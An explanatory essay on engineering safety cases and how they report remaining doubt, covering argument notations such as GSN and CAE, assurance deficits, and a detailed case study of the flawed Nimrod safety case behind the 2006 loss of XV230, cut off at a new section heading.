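# Safety cases and how they report the uncertainty that remains

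## What is a safety case, and where does doubt enter it?

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and aircraft write safety cases, and regulators or senior managers read them before letting a system operate. Since 2025, AI developers have taken up the practice, and they also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers their models pose. The evidence never removes all doubt, so whoever decides whether to go ahead depends on how the safety case describes the doubt that remains.

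*The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra of the London firm Adelard, gives a classic definition of a safety case as documented evidence that amounts to a "convincing and valid argument" that a system is adequately safe for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The word "adequately" implies that some risk remains. The claim holds only for that purpose and setting, so a safety case for an insulin pump on a hospital ward does not cover the same pump in a patient's kitchen. The argument must be both convincing and valid, since it can easily be one without the other. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of the same form about any critical property, such as security or reliability.

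### Origins

Safety cases developed in British industry. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces them to the nuclear sector, which began writing them for its designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957 and was legally required to do so from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods to the people who run the plant. Parliament followed with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. NCC Group (2026), a British security consultancy, says in a set of slides that safety cases arose because a law that sets a goal but no method obliges operators to show why their activity meets the goal.

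Two disasters led to the wider adoption of safety cases. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 in 1988. At the time of the explosion, the offshore industry was still working under an older system of work permits. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, endorsed the Robens approach and recommended safety cases for offshore installations. Rushby reports that within a decade of the change, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75 per cent. However, this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of the industry's other changes after Piper Alpha.

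Early safety cases were long narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor type whose shutdown system relied on computers, engineers had no good way to include software in such a narrative. They therefore demanded an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Yet as late as 1995, three researchers who studied industrial safety cases reported, in a passage that Rushby quotes, that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the argument. Engineers then turned to diagrams, and industries from medical devices to defence have since adopted structured cases of this kind. Software that learns from data is also hard to fit into this method. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) identifies gaps that engineers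 would have to close before autonomous AI systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Suppose a nuclear plant has a system that shuts down the reactor when the pressure in the cooling circuit rises too high. Sensors measure the pressure, and when the software detects a reading above a limit, it releases the control rods, which stop the reaction. Each time the system has to act is called a demand. The plant's owner claims that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

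The owner has two items of evidence. The first is a hazard analysis, in which engineers listed the ways the system could fail to act and how the design addresses each. The second is a log of 4,603 simulated demands. In each one, engineers fed the software artificial readings of rising pressure and checked that it ordered a shutdown, which it did every time.

A safety case also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument here is as follows. The system can miss a demand through a cause that the engineers foresaw or one that they did not. For every cause they foresaw, the hazard analysis describes a countermeasure, such as a spare sensor. For causes they did not foresee, the engineers rely on the trials. A system that failed on 1 in 1,000 demands or more would very probably have failed at least once in 4,603. This system did not fail, so its true failure rate is below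 1 in 1,000.

Older forms of assurance leave the argument unwritten. Rushby's example is DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit account of why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. A committee presumably had reasons, and aircraft software has had an excellent record. But an outsider can check only whether a manufacturer met the objectives. With a written argument, an outsider can also point to the sentence that fails to convince.

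### Toulmin's scheme

The notations that engineers now use for such arguments go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how people argue in practice, in courtrooms and laboratories. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out the six elements of Toulmin's scheme. The claim is the conclusion, and the data are the facts that support it. The warrant explains why such data bear on such a claim, and the backing shows that the warrant holds. The qualifier states how strongly the claim holds, in words such as "probably", "as a rule" or "almost certainly". The rebuttal gives the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

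The argument from the reactor trials fits the scheme. The system did not fail in 4,603 simulated demands (data). A system that failed on 1 in 1,000 demands or more would almost surely have failed at least once in that many (warrant), which follows from the mathematics of repeated trials (backing). So, with 99 per cent confidence (qualifier), the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands (claim), unless real demands differ from the simulated ones in a way that matters (rebuttal). Without the qualifier and the rebuttal, the argument would still look complete, but a reader could not tell how sure to be of the claim or what would overturn it.

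### The two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of engineers, maintains its definition, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the third version. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle (a goal) contains a claim, and a circle (a solution) refers to an item of evidence. A parallelogram (a strategy) may appear between a goal and the goals beneath it to describe the reasoning that connects them. A context element fixes what a goal is about, for instance by referring to a design document. An oval marked A holds an assumption, which the diagram's author asserts and deliberately does not support. An oval marked J holds a justification, which is the author's reason for including a goal, phrasing it in a certain way or choosing a strategy. A hollow diamond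 under a goal or strategy marks a line of argument that the author has not developed.

Two kinds of arrow connect these shapes. An arrow with a solid head means SupportedBy and runs from a goal down to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head means InContextOf and points to contexts, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, because a goal that supported itself would prove nothing.

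For the reactor, the top rectangle would hold the claim about 1 in 1,000 demands, with contexts that refer to the plant and the software version. A strategy would divide the argument into foreseen and unforeseen causes of failure. Two goals would sit below it, one that the design counters each foreseen cause and one that the trials rule out frequent failure from any other cause. The hazard analysis and the test log would be in circles at the bottom.

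Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is Adelard's notation and has fewer parts. A claim asserts a property of the system or part of it. For Bishop and colleagues, evidence may be a fact, an assumption, or a lower-level claim with its own support. The argument links the evidence to the claim. It can be deterministic, like a formal proof; probabilistic, like the inference from the reactor trials; or qualitative, like an appeal to staff experience or to compliance with a quality standard. All else being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and probabilistic arguments to qualitative ones.

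Adelard later added a small set of standard argument steps, which it calls blocks. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues explain in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that the blocks came from a study of real safety cases and help authors keep strict deductions apart from weaker inferences. An author can use a block to split a claim into parts, replace a vague claim with a measurable one, or apply a result from a model to the real system. Each block has side conditions that the author must show to hold. In the reactor case, the side conditions for the step from simulator to plant deserve the most attention.

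| Toulmin | CAE | GSN | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal | The system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Data | Evidence | Solution | Hazard analysis; log of 4,603 simulated demands |
| Warrant | Argument | Strategy | A less reliable system would very probably have failed in the trials |
| Backing | Argument | Justification | The mathematics of repeated trials |
| Qualifier | No element | No element in the core notation | "With 99 per cent confidence" |
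| Rebuttal | No element | No element in the core notation; a "challenge" since 2021 | "Unless real demands differ from simulated ones" |

The correspondence is rough in places. GSN authors may omit strategies and justifications, and SCSC advises that a reader should be able to delete every strategy without damaging the logic. Rushby dislikes this freedom because, if the author does not write down why two lower goals are enough to establish the upper one, different readers will supply different reasons without knowing that they disagree. CAE practice puts more weight on the written justification of each step, while GSN practice puts more on the overall structure of the argument.

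The two empty rows, the qualifier and the rebuttal, matter most here because Toulmin used them to express doubt. Bishop and colleagues leave both out when they map his scheme onto CAE, and merge warrant and backing into "argument". Their summary of Toulmin also lists only four elements. In core GSN, an author who draws a solid arrow asserts that the truth of the lower goals is "sufficient to establish" the upper goal, and there is no weaker arrow for "makes likely". SCSC adds that a diagram only records what its author asserts, and that readers must judge for themselves how strong the support is. An author can also write a number into a goal. In a sample diagram from the standard, one goal is that a certain hazard has a probability below one in a million per year. That number describes how often the hazard will occur, but not how sure the author is of it.

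Toulmin's rebuttal survived as an assumption. In one of SCSC's introductory examples, the strategy is to argue from the elimination of all hazards, and an oval beside it contains the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. Toulmin would have written the same content as a warning, "unless we have missed a hazard", rather than as a premise.

Engineers have since tried to put the missing parts back. Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, sketched a formal way to state rebuttals to an assurance case, on the ground that change and vagueness in modern systems make rebuttals unavoidable. SCSC's 2021 version added two optional extensions. With one, an author can mark any link in the diagram and attach a separate argument for trusting that link. With the other, a critic can draw a challenge against any element or link and cross out whatever the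 challenge defeats. (A reason for doubt that someone records in this way is now commonly called a defeater.)

Hawkins concludes that the existing notations already contain everything a good safety case needs and blames bad ones on poor practice. That has been a fair claim about the symbols since 2021, but an author can use none of the new ones and still produce a diagram that looks finished, so the notation does nothing to discourage leaving doubts out. Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence altogether. Toulmin had in mind fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not even agree on the premises. Rushby would rather start from logic, where anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion.

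### Where doubt enters the reactor case

Safety engineers call a gap in knowledge about a system and its behaviour an assurance deficit. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* treats such gaps as unavoidable, since nobody can know everything about a system and its environment. The reactor case has several, in different parts of the argument.

Some of the doubt lies in the wording of the claim. If the claim doesn't specify whether a shutdown that comes two seconds late counts as a failure, the test log may show a success where the plant would have suffered damage. "The system" is also ambiguous. The engineers fed artificial readings to the software, so the trials bypassed the real sensors and control rods, but the claim covers those too. SCSC warns against letting a term's meaning shift in this way: if "software" means everything that runs on the computer in an upper goal but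 only a single application further down, part of the upper goal is left unsupported. SCSC also advises authors to check their use of "all", "any" and "every" carefully, and to avoid claims that are too modest. The claim that some hazards have been identified, for example, is true and easy to support but tells readers nothing useful.

The hazard analysis contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. For example, two pressure sensors that the design treats as independent might share one narrow pipe to the cooling circuit, so a single blockage would disable both. If no engineer listed this hazard, the design has no countermeasure for it, and the trials could not have exposed it because the simulator never used the pipe. An author can describe the method of the hazard analysis as evidence that the list is complete. That helps, but Rushby concedes that an author who is not omniscient cannot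 rule out an unknown condition that would invalidate the argument.

The case also rests on assumptions about use, for example that maintenance crews never leave a sensor channel switched off, or that the plant keeps to the power levels for which the engineers chose the pressure limit. In GSN, an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, so authors need not repeat it. This keeps the diagram tidy, but a specialist who reviews one branch can overlook an assumption on which that branch depends. SCSC illustrates such a gap with a hypothetical insulin pump that patients may have altered. The response in the sample argument is that no reports of tampering exist, and that consistency checks inside the pump would very likely detect it. The checks are the better answer, because a patient who has tampered with a pump has little reason to report it.

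Doubt can also enter in the step from the evidence to the claim. A perfect record in the simulator supports a conclusion about the plant only if real demands resemble the simulated ones in speed, in starting conditions and in how often each type occurs. If the engineers simulated only sudden rises in pressure, nobody knows how the software handles slow ones. SCSC mentions a subtler mismatch, in processor speed between the test computer and the one in service. Hawkins calls this type of doubt an undercutting challenge, in which the claim may well be true but the evidence no longer supports it. A report of an actual missed shutdown would be a rebuttal in the strict sense, because it is evidence for the opposite conclusion.

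Finally, the evidence itself may be bad. The log may belong to an earlier version of the software, or the automatic checker may have been unable to recognise a late shutdown. A technician may have blamed a failed trial on the test equipment, run it again and kept only the second result. SCSC raises two questions about any document that a case relies on, whether it is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate to the purpose. The pump example pursues the first question as far as possible faults in the word processor that produced the design documents. It also shows how to deal with a small gap. The case's author names the gap, checks for evidence against the assumption that fills it, and works out how much of the argument would be weakened if that assumption were wrong.

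For an assurance deficit that matters more, the University of York guidance lists four responses. With the untested slow rises in pressure, the owner could change the design by adding a second, independent trip that responds to temperature, or restrict operation to keep the plant out of the states in which slow rises occur. The engineers could run new trials to fill the gap, or the owner could accept the risk that comes with not knowing. If the owner restricts operation, experience in operation may later close the gap and allow the restrictions to be lifted.

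SCSC describes another option for an author who runs out of evidence, which is to weaken the claim. For example, the log might support the claim "Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 sudden rises in pressure". The author then has to check every claim higher in the structure that relied on the stronger version, and may have to weaken the top-level claim too. This does much to keep a safety case honest, but it is especially unwelcome shortly before a licence application.

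### Why the argument is inductive

A safety case is an inductive argument, so its premises can strongly support its conclusion but, unlike those of a deductive argument, can't guarantee it even if they are true. Engineers can't test every path through even moderately complex software or know everything about the environment in which it will run. In the reactor trials, for example, a system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands would still have about a 1 in 100 chance of getting through 4,603 demands without a failure. Even perfect trials on a perfect simulator therefore leave open the possibility that the claim is false.

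How much of the argument has to be inductive is a matter of dispute. Rushby separates the steps that derive one claim from other claims from the steps that derive a claim from evidence, and wants every step between claims to be deductive. He starts from an inductive step in which the premises p₁ to pₙ make a conclusion c likely:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

There must be some missing premise, a, that would make the step watertight:

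a AND p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

(The original premises may need adjusting to fit with a.) If no such premise is imaginable, the step was a fallacy. Anything the author knows about a belongs in the argument, and if the author knows nothing about it, nobody can estimate how much doubt its absence creates. Rushby concludes that authors should choose claims that do imply one another and confine the doubt to the steps from evidence to claims, where it can be judged by weighing the evidence. In the reactor case, a would be the premise that simulated demands resemble real ones in every respect that matters, and once written down, it would be a claim that needs its own evidence.

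The obvious objection is that the list of missing premises has no end. Rushby illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of science, in which a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature provided that nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. He grants that claiming to have listed every condition that matters is, philosophically, hubris, but he defends the claim on practical grounds. An author who writes "this follows" gives reviewers something definite to attack, instead of excusing the gap in advance with "this probably follows".

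That is a good reason to build the argument his way, but doing so makes the remaining doubt harder to see. In Rushby's scheme, once the evidence for a claim passes some threshold, the author treats the claim as a fact and uses it to support the claims above it, without carrying the remaining doubt upward. The top-level conclusion then follows strictly from claims treated as facts, and a reader has to go down to the lowest level to learn that each was only nearly certain. Rushby does not dispute that the case as a whole remains inductive, but the person who approves the system may read only the top level.

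### Remaining risk and remaining doubt

A safety case ends with some residual risk, which is the chance and severity of the harm that remains after all safeguards are in place. It also ends with residual uncertainty, which is what the evidence leaves unknown about whether a claim or a risk estimate is right.

If the reactor needs its shutdown system once a year, and the system fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, the chance of at least one failure in forty years is about 4 per cent. That chance is part of the residual risk, and it remains even if everyone knows the failure rate exactly. The residual uncertainty is about whether the rate really is 1 in 1,000, or is 1 in 50 because of a blocked pipe that nobody has considered. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. Another year of trials may reduce the uncertainty without changing the risk, while a new design may reduce the risk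 but increase the uncertainty, because it has no operating record.

A related distinction is between chance variation and lack of knowledge. Whether a relay sticks on the night the system needs it is a matter of chance. Engineers can measure how often relays of that type stick, but more study will not tell them when one will. Whether the software contains a fault that a slow rise in pressure would trigger is a matter of knowledge, because the fault either exists already or does not, and an engineer with enough time could find out. Risk estimates deal mainly with chance variation, and assurance deficits are gaps in knowledge. This distinction does not exactly match the one between residual risk and residual uncertainty, because an undiscovered fault adds to the real risk but is missing from the estimate.

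Confidence is how strongly the evidence and the argument justify belief in a claim, whatever level of risk the claim states. An owner may have high confidence that one system has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and low confidence that another has a rate of 1 in 100,000. Someone who hears only the rates will prefer the second system. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues proposed building two separate trees of claims, one about the system's behaviour and one about the quality of the safety case. Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from the argument about confidence, and finds that most safety cases combine them into one long, rambling argument in which a reader can hardly find either.

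Some residual uncertainty is deliberate. DO-178B, the predecessor of the current aircraft guideline, applied 66 objectives to the most critical software and 28 to software at level D, the fourth of its five levels. Rushby concludes that the implicit safety case for the lower levels has flaws by design, since regulators accept more doubt where less is at stake. This is acceptable, but it would be improper to describe both kinds of software with the same unqualified sentence.

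Sentences of that sort are closure-style claims, which present a safety question as settled without stating what doubt remains. Examples are "the shutdown system is safe" and "testing has demonstrated that the system meets its reliability target". A less obvious example is "the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands", which gives a figure for risk but omits how sure anyone is of it. A closure-style claim need not be false, and bare statements are useful inside an argument. SCSC requires every GSN goal to be a plain proposition, which is much easier to test than a hedged one. The problem arises when the top goal is taken out of the diagram and used as the summary that a decision-maker reads. The owner of the reactor could write instead that the software ordered a shutdown in all 4,603 simulated demands; that this supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence,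 provided that real demands resemble the simulated ones; and that nobody has yet tested slow rises in pressure or the pipes to the sensors.

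## What went wrong with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft?

In March 2005 the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. Eighteen months later one of the fleet, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. The safety case already included the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, but marks beside it showed that nobody had finished assessing it.

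### The fire

According to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account of the accident by the consultancy Aerossurance, the crew of XV230 received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke beneath the floor eleven minutes after refuelling from a tanker in flight. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards the pilot of a Harrier several thousand feet above reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

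The RAF's Board of Inquiry had photographs and some recovered recording equipment, but most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. The Board concluded that fuel had probably escaped into the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment on the right-hand side, and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he was less certain where the fuel came from. He thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking fuel coupling. He considered a third source, a coupling damaged by a failure of the duct, much less likely.

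Manufacturers had created this danger in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit, the Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP), in about 1979, and made the in-flight refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

### Who wrote, checked and accepted the case

The safety case was supposed to find and reduce the hazards that could destroy a Nimrod before an aircraft was lost. Work on it began in April 2001, before MOD regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review reproduced in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*.

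BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases. It delivered its reports to the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group responsible for supporting the fleet. The team accepted them and then carried out the third phase itself, which included deciding what to do about the hazards BAE Systems had not resolved. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser.

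BAE Systems was supposed to write the safety case, QinetiQ to check it, and the project team to act as the customer. But BAE Systems was assessing designs it had inherited, and the project team wrote the last part of the case itself. Haddon-Cave found that the team also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the whole case. QinetiQ never clarified its role.

### Open, unclassified and closed hazards

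Engineers keep a hazard log, which lists every identified hazard and the action taken on it. The log is the primary source of the arguments in a safety case under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, which is current guidance, not the rules of 2001 to 2005. Engineers may close a hazard that no longer applies, but they should not delete it.

A hazard is open while work on it remains, such as an inspection or a calculation. It is closed once the people responsible have dealt with it, or have judged the remaining risk acceptable and recorded why. Classification is a separate step, in which an engineer estimates how severe the resulting accident would be and how likely it is, then uses both estimates to assign the hazard to a risk category. If a hazard is unclassified, nobody has yet rated its risk. In the terms of the reactor example, an open hazard is an assurance deficit that the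 author has admitted.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. At least one hazard was in both groups, so together they made up less than 70 per cent of the total. For many of these hazards, the company made only a vague recommendation for further work.

A log in that state can be an honest interim report, and the project team could have used it to decide where to send its engineers next. Haddon-Cave found the analysis full of errors, but his most serious charge was about how BAE Systems presented it. He found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off. He also found that it "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open and unclassified.

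The other two organisations, QinetiQ and the project team, could have found this out by reading BAE Systems' reports. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the task with little supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and also signed off the work. The two approvals therefore added no evidence that the analysis was sound. Anyone who later took them as independent confirmation would have had more confidence in the aircraft than the log justified.

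### Hazard H73

BAE Systems had identified the fire risk from the cross-feed and SCP duct and recorded it in the log as H73. But it did not assess the hazard properly, and it handed H73 over open and unclassified. In the reactor example, by contrast, no engineer had thought of the blocked pipe, so nobody could have asked about it.

In November 2004, when the safety case was still about four months from completion, the SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. This was direct evidence that the duct could fail in service, and Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call".

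After accepting BAE Systems' work, the project team gave each outstanding hazard a risk category, a step that the Review calls "sentencing". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these ratings inadequate, flawed and unrealistic. The team rated H73 "Tolerable". Safety engineers normally use that word for a risk that is worth running because reducing it further would cost far more than it gained. The rating implies that someone has estimated the risk and weighed it against the cost of a remedy.

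This rating did more damage than the gap it replaced. The log at the handover showed that the risk from the duct was unknown. After the sentencing, it listed the risk as known and acceptable, although the team had done no adequate work in between to justify the change. The team had turned residual uncertainty into a statement about residual risk by filling in an empty field. A manager who measured progress by the number of open hazards would have seen an improvement.

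### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a belief that nearly everyone involved shared. The Nimrod had flown successfully for 30 years, so they assumed that it was "safe anyway", and the safety case became a matter of paperwork and ticked boxes. (Psychologists would recognise a form of confirmation bias.)

A safety case should take account of a long service record, but this record covered several different aircraft under one name. The combination of cross-feed duct, SCP and permanent refuelling equipment had existed only since about 1989, twelve years before work on the case began. Earlier flying therefore provided no evidence about a fuel overflow during refuelling in that configuration. Seals and couplings also behave differently as they age, and the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan were placing heavier demands on the fleet. These changes made the record an uncertain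 guide to the fleet's future, much as the simulator log was to real demands on the reactor.

The belief that the aircraft was safe also removed the reason to look for dangers. An engineer who holds that belief will treat an open hazard as incomplete paperwork rather than an urgent problem. Aerossurance reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of twelve faults that he found in a significant proportion of the MOD's safety cases, and several of them follow from this attitude. Authors wrote cases to show that the aircraft was safe, which was the answer they wanted. Auditors looked at how a team had produced a case and paid little attention to its content. The MOD routinely paid outside consultants, some of whom had perhaps never seen the aircraft, for large volumes of documents that then sat on a shelf. For an old aircraft, the work could also become what he called archaeology, the interpretation of decades-old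 records.

### The pressure on the project team

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Review's chapter on the years from 1998 to 2006, partly explains why nobody at the MOD read the reports properly. A team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. The notes of a meeting that September describe the team's concerns as emotive "crew-room level" comment without evidence. The MOD then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and reorganised it repeatedly. One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets.

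Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, had to deliver these savings while supporting aircraft in two conflicts. The Nimrod's replacement was also late, and without that delay XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006. Baber said in an interview that his superiors had at times not supervised him enough, and that he felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed the tier of senior officers directly above him in the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, but he did not think the pressures excused them.

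The budget cuts help to explain why the customer was inattentive. They explain much less about the handover meetings, because BAE Systems, which failed to disclose the open hazards, was not the organisation under those cuts. Haddon-Cave described rushed work and corner-cutting at BAE Systems and questioned its ethical culture. He also held three of its managers, three members of the project team and two people at QinetiQ primarily responsible for their organisations' parts in the failure, and criticised two former heads of defence logistics for the years of cuts.

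### The recommendations

The Review made 90 recommendations. Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to bring safety case work back in-house and to change the name to "Risk Case". As Hawkins quotes him, the new name was meant to emphasise that the documents "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, another consultancy's summary, gives his definition of a Risk Case as a "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He also proposed that a Risk Case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (SHAPED). Front-line staff should play a major part in producing and updating it, and its authors should revise it in the light of experience in service.

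These proposals directly address the faults he had found. People who fly and maintain an aircraft know where fuel collects, and an officer is more likely to read 20 pages than 2,000. Under the new name, the author has to account for the aircraft's risks, and so must at least list them, instead of collecting reassuring facts to show that it is safe.

None of the six qualities requires an author to say what remains unknown. Brevity can make authors less likely to do so, since writers often cut doubts and conditions first. BAE Systems' oral account at the handover was presumably both succinct and easy to understand. A rule that the first page of every case must state how many hazards are open, and which could destroy the aircraft, would have addressed the Nimrod failure more directly than a general preference for short documents.

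The government accepted many of the proposed institutional reforms. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that in December 2009 Bob Ainsworth, then Defence Secretary, told MPs about plans for a military aviation authority, new arrangements for managing airworthiness and changes in the MOD's relationship with industry. The Military Aviation Authority was set up the following April. It did not adopt the new name for safety cases, and its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system "is safe" for a given use. The manual also acknowledges that people too often use these cases merely to store evidence, without connecting it to the claim.

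### Replies from those criticised

Both companies responded briefly when the Review appeared. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reproduces their statements. QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it, and BAE Systems said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Strictly speaking, BAE Systems was right, since investigators had almost no wreckage and Haddon-Cave himself ranked the possible fuel sources without proving any of them. But its reply does not answer the main criticism. Wherever the fire started, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and, on Haddon-Cave's account, kept quiet about it.

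Before the Review came out, Baber told the coroner's inquest that the team had made mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault, according to the trade publication Army Technology. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. His evidence helps in judging how much Haddon-Cave relied on hindsight. Haddon-Cave identified a refuelling overflow as the most likely source of the fuel by using new evidence that no safety engineer could have had in 2004. But an engineer only needed to notice that fuel could reach a duct hot enough to ignite it, not to know which source would leak, and H73 shows that somebody had noticed this.

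Baber also has defenders. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a web page hostile to Haddon-Cave, argues that Baber should have inherited a safety case, because regulations already required a continuous one for the Nimrod, and that he did more than his predecessors by commissioning the work at all. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, claims that the MOD cut its direct airworthiness budget by 28 per cent three times in succession from 1991, well before the period on which Haddon-Cave concentrated. Both pages are partisan, and the budget figures need checking against MOD records. If their claims are correct, they weaken Haddon-Cave's account of when the decline began and how much blame individual officers deserve, but not his findings about the open hazards or the unread reports.

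### How far one accident can support a general claim

The Review sat in MOD premises with some staff seconded from the ministry, and it was not a public inquiry with statutory powers, although the London Review of Books cited its severity and its naming of individuals as proof of independence. Its account of who signed documents without reading them is strong evidence about this safety case. Haddon-Cave's unqualified claim that a proper case "would have" saved XV230 is weaker, because it concerns something that did not happen. To save the aircraft, engineers would have had to assess H73 correctly, and the MOD would then have had to pay for a remedy or stop the flights while it was trying to save money.

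Hawkins sees the accident as evidence that safety cases are crucial to safety, but only when people use them effectively. That condition makes the view hard to test. After any accident, a defender can blame the particular safety case, and a critic can blame the method for producing bad cases so easily. Hawkins names Nancy Leveson as probably the best-known of those critics. The Nimrod accident is consistent with both arguments. Other precautions also failed. Haddon-Cave found that nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed earlier duct failures, and either exercise might have exposed the danger without a safety case.

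In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues say that a real test of the practice would require researchers to establish which needs safety cases are meant to meet, explain step by step how they meet or fail to meet them, and then find suitable ways to measure the results. The Nimrod is an unusually well-documented example of the practice going badly, but it can't show how often that happens, because Haddon-Cave examined this safety case only after an aircraft had burned. Another fleet could have had an equally careless safety case but no accident, and no inquiry would have examined its hazard log.

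## How do audits, oversight boards and launch decisions favour unqualified claims?

A safety case passes through many people between the engineer who runs a test and the manager who approves a launch, and most of them have some reason to leave doubts out. Authors look for evidence that supports the claim, and auditors check the paperwork. Each summary is shorter than the last, and the manager at the end can only say yes or no. Investigators have found these effects in particular accidents, including the loss of the Nimrod. Few researchers have looked for them in organisations that have had no accident, so it is much harder to say how common they are there.

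### Authors who look for support

After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, many people in the United States suggested that safety cases would prevent another such disaster. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the presidential commission on the oil spill, argued against the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. Her first objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits an existing opinion. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will collect the tests that it passed. Reviewers have the same bias, so they may not catch what the engineer missed.

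In the reactor example, the log of 4,603 successful trials supports the owner's claim, so the author will use it. Discovering that nobody had tested slow rises in pressure would require asking which demands the simulator never produced, and an author who only has to support the claim has no reason to ask that.

Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which an authority sets procedures based on past experience. Leveson argues that a company that must follow a fixed process does not choose what to tell the regulator, so it cannot leave out the unfavourable part.

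Several engineers on the list disagreed. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Tracy White (2014) accepted that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, but asked whether anyone would begin without expecting it to be, and whether that counts as bias. Another contributor to the same discussion knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment to both civil aerospace authorities and safety-case regulators, and saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked.

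All of this is testimony from practitioners. Leveson's statement that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect is also testimony, since she gives no count. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an untainted safety case. But the year before, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, had told the mailing list that the basic experiments still needed doing. He wanted to know whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and how far someone can prime a reviewer to believe that a system is safe. Confirmation bias is well established in psychology, but it was still unclear how strongly it affects safety cases and whether it affects them more than other kinds of assurance.

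### Safety work that cannot find a problem

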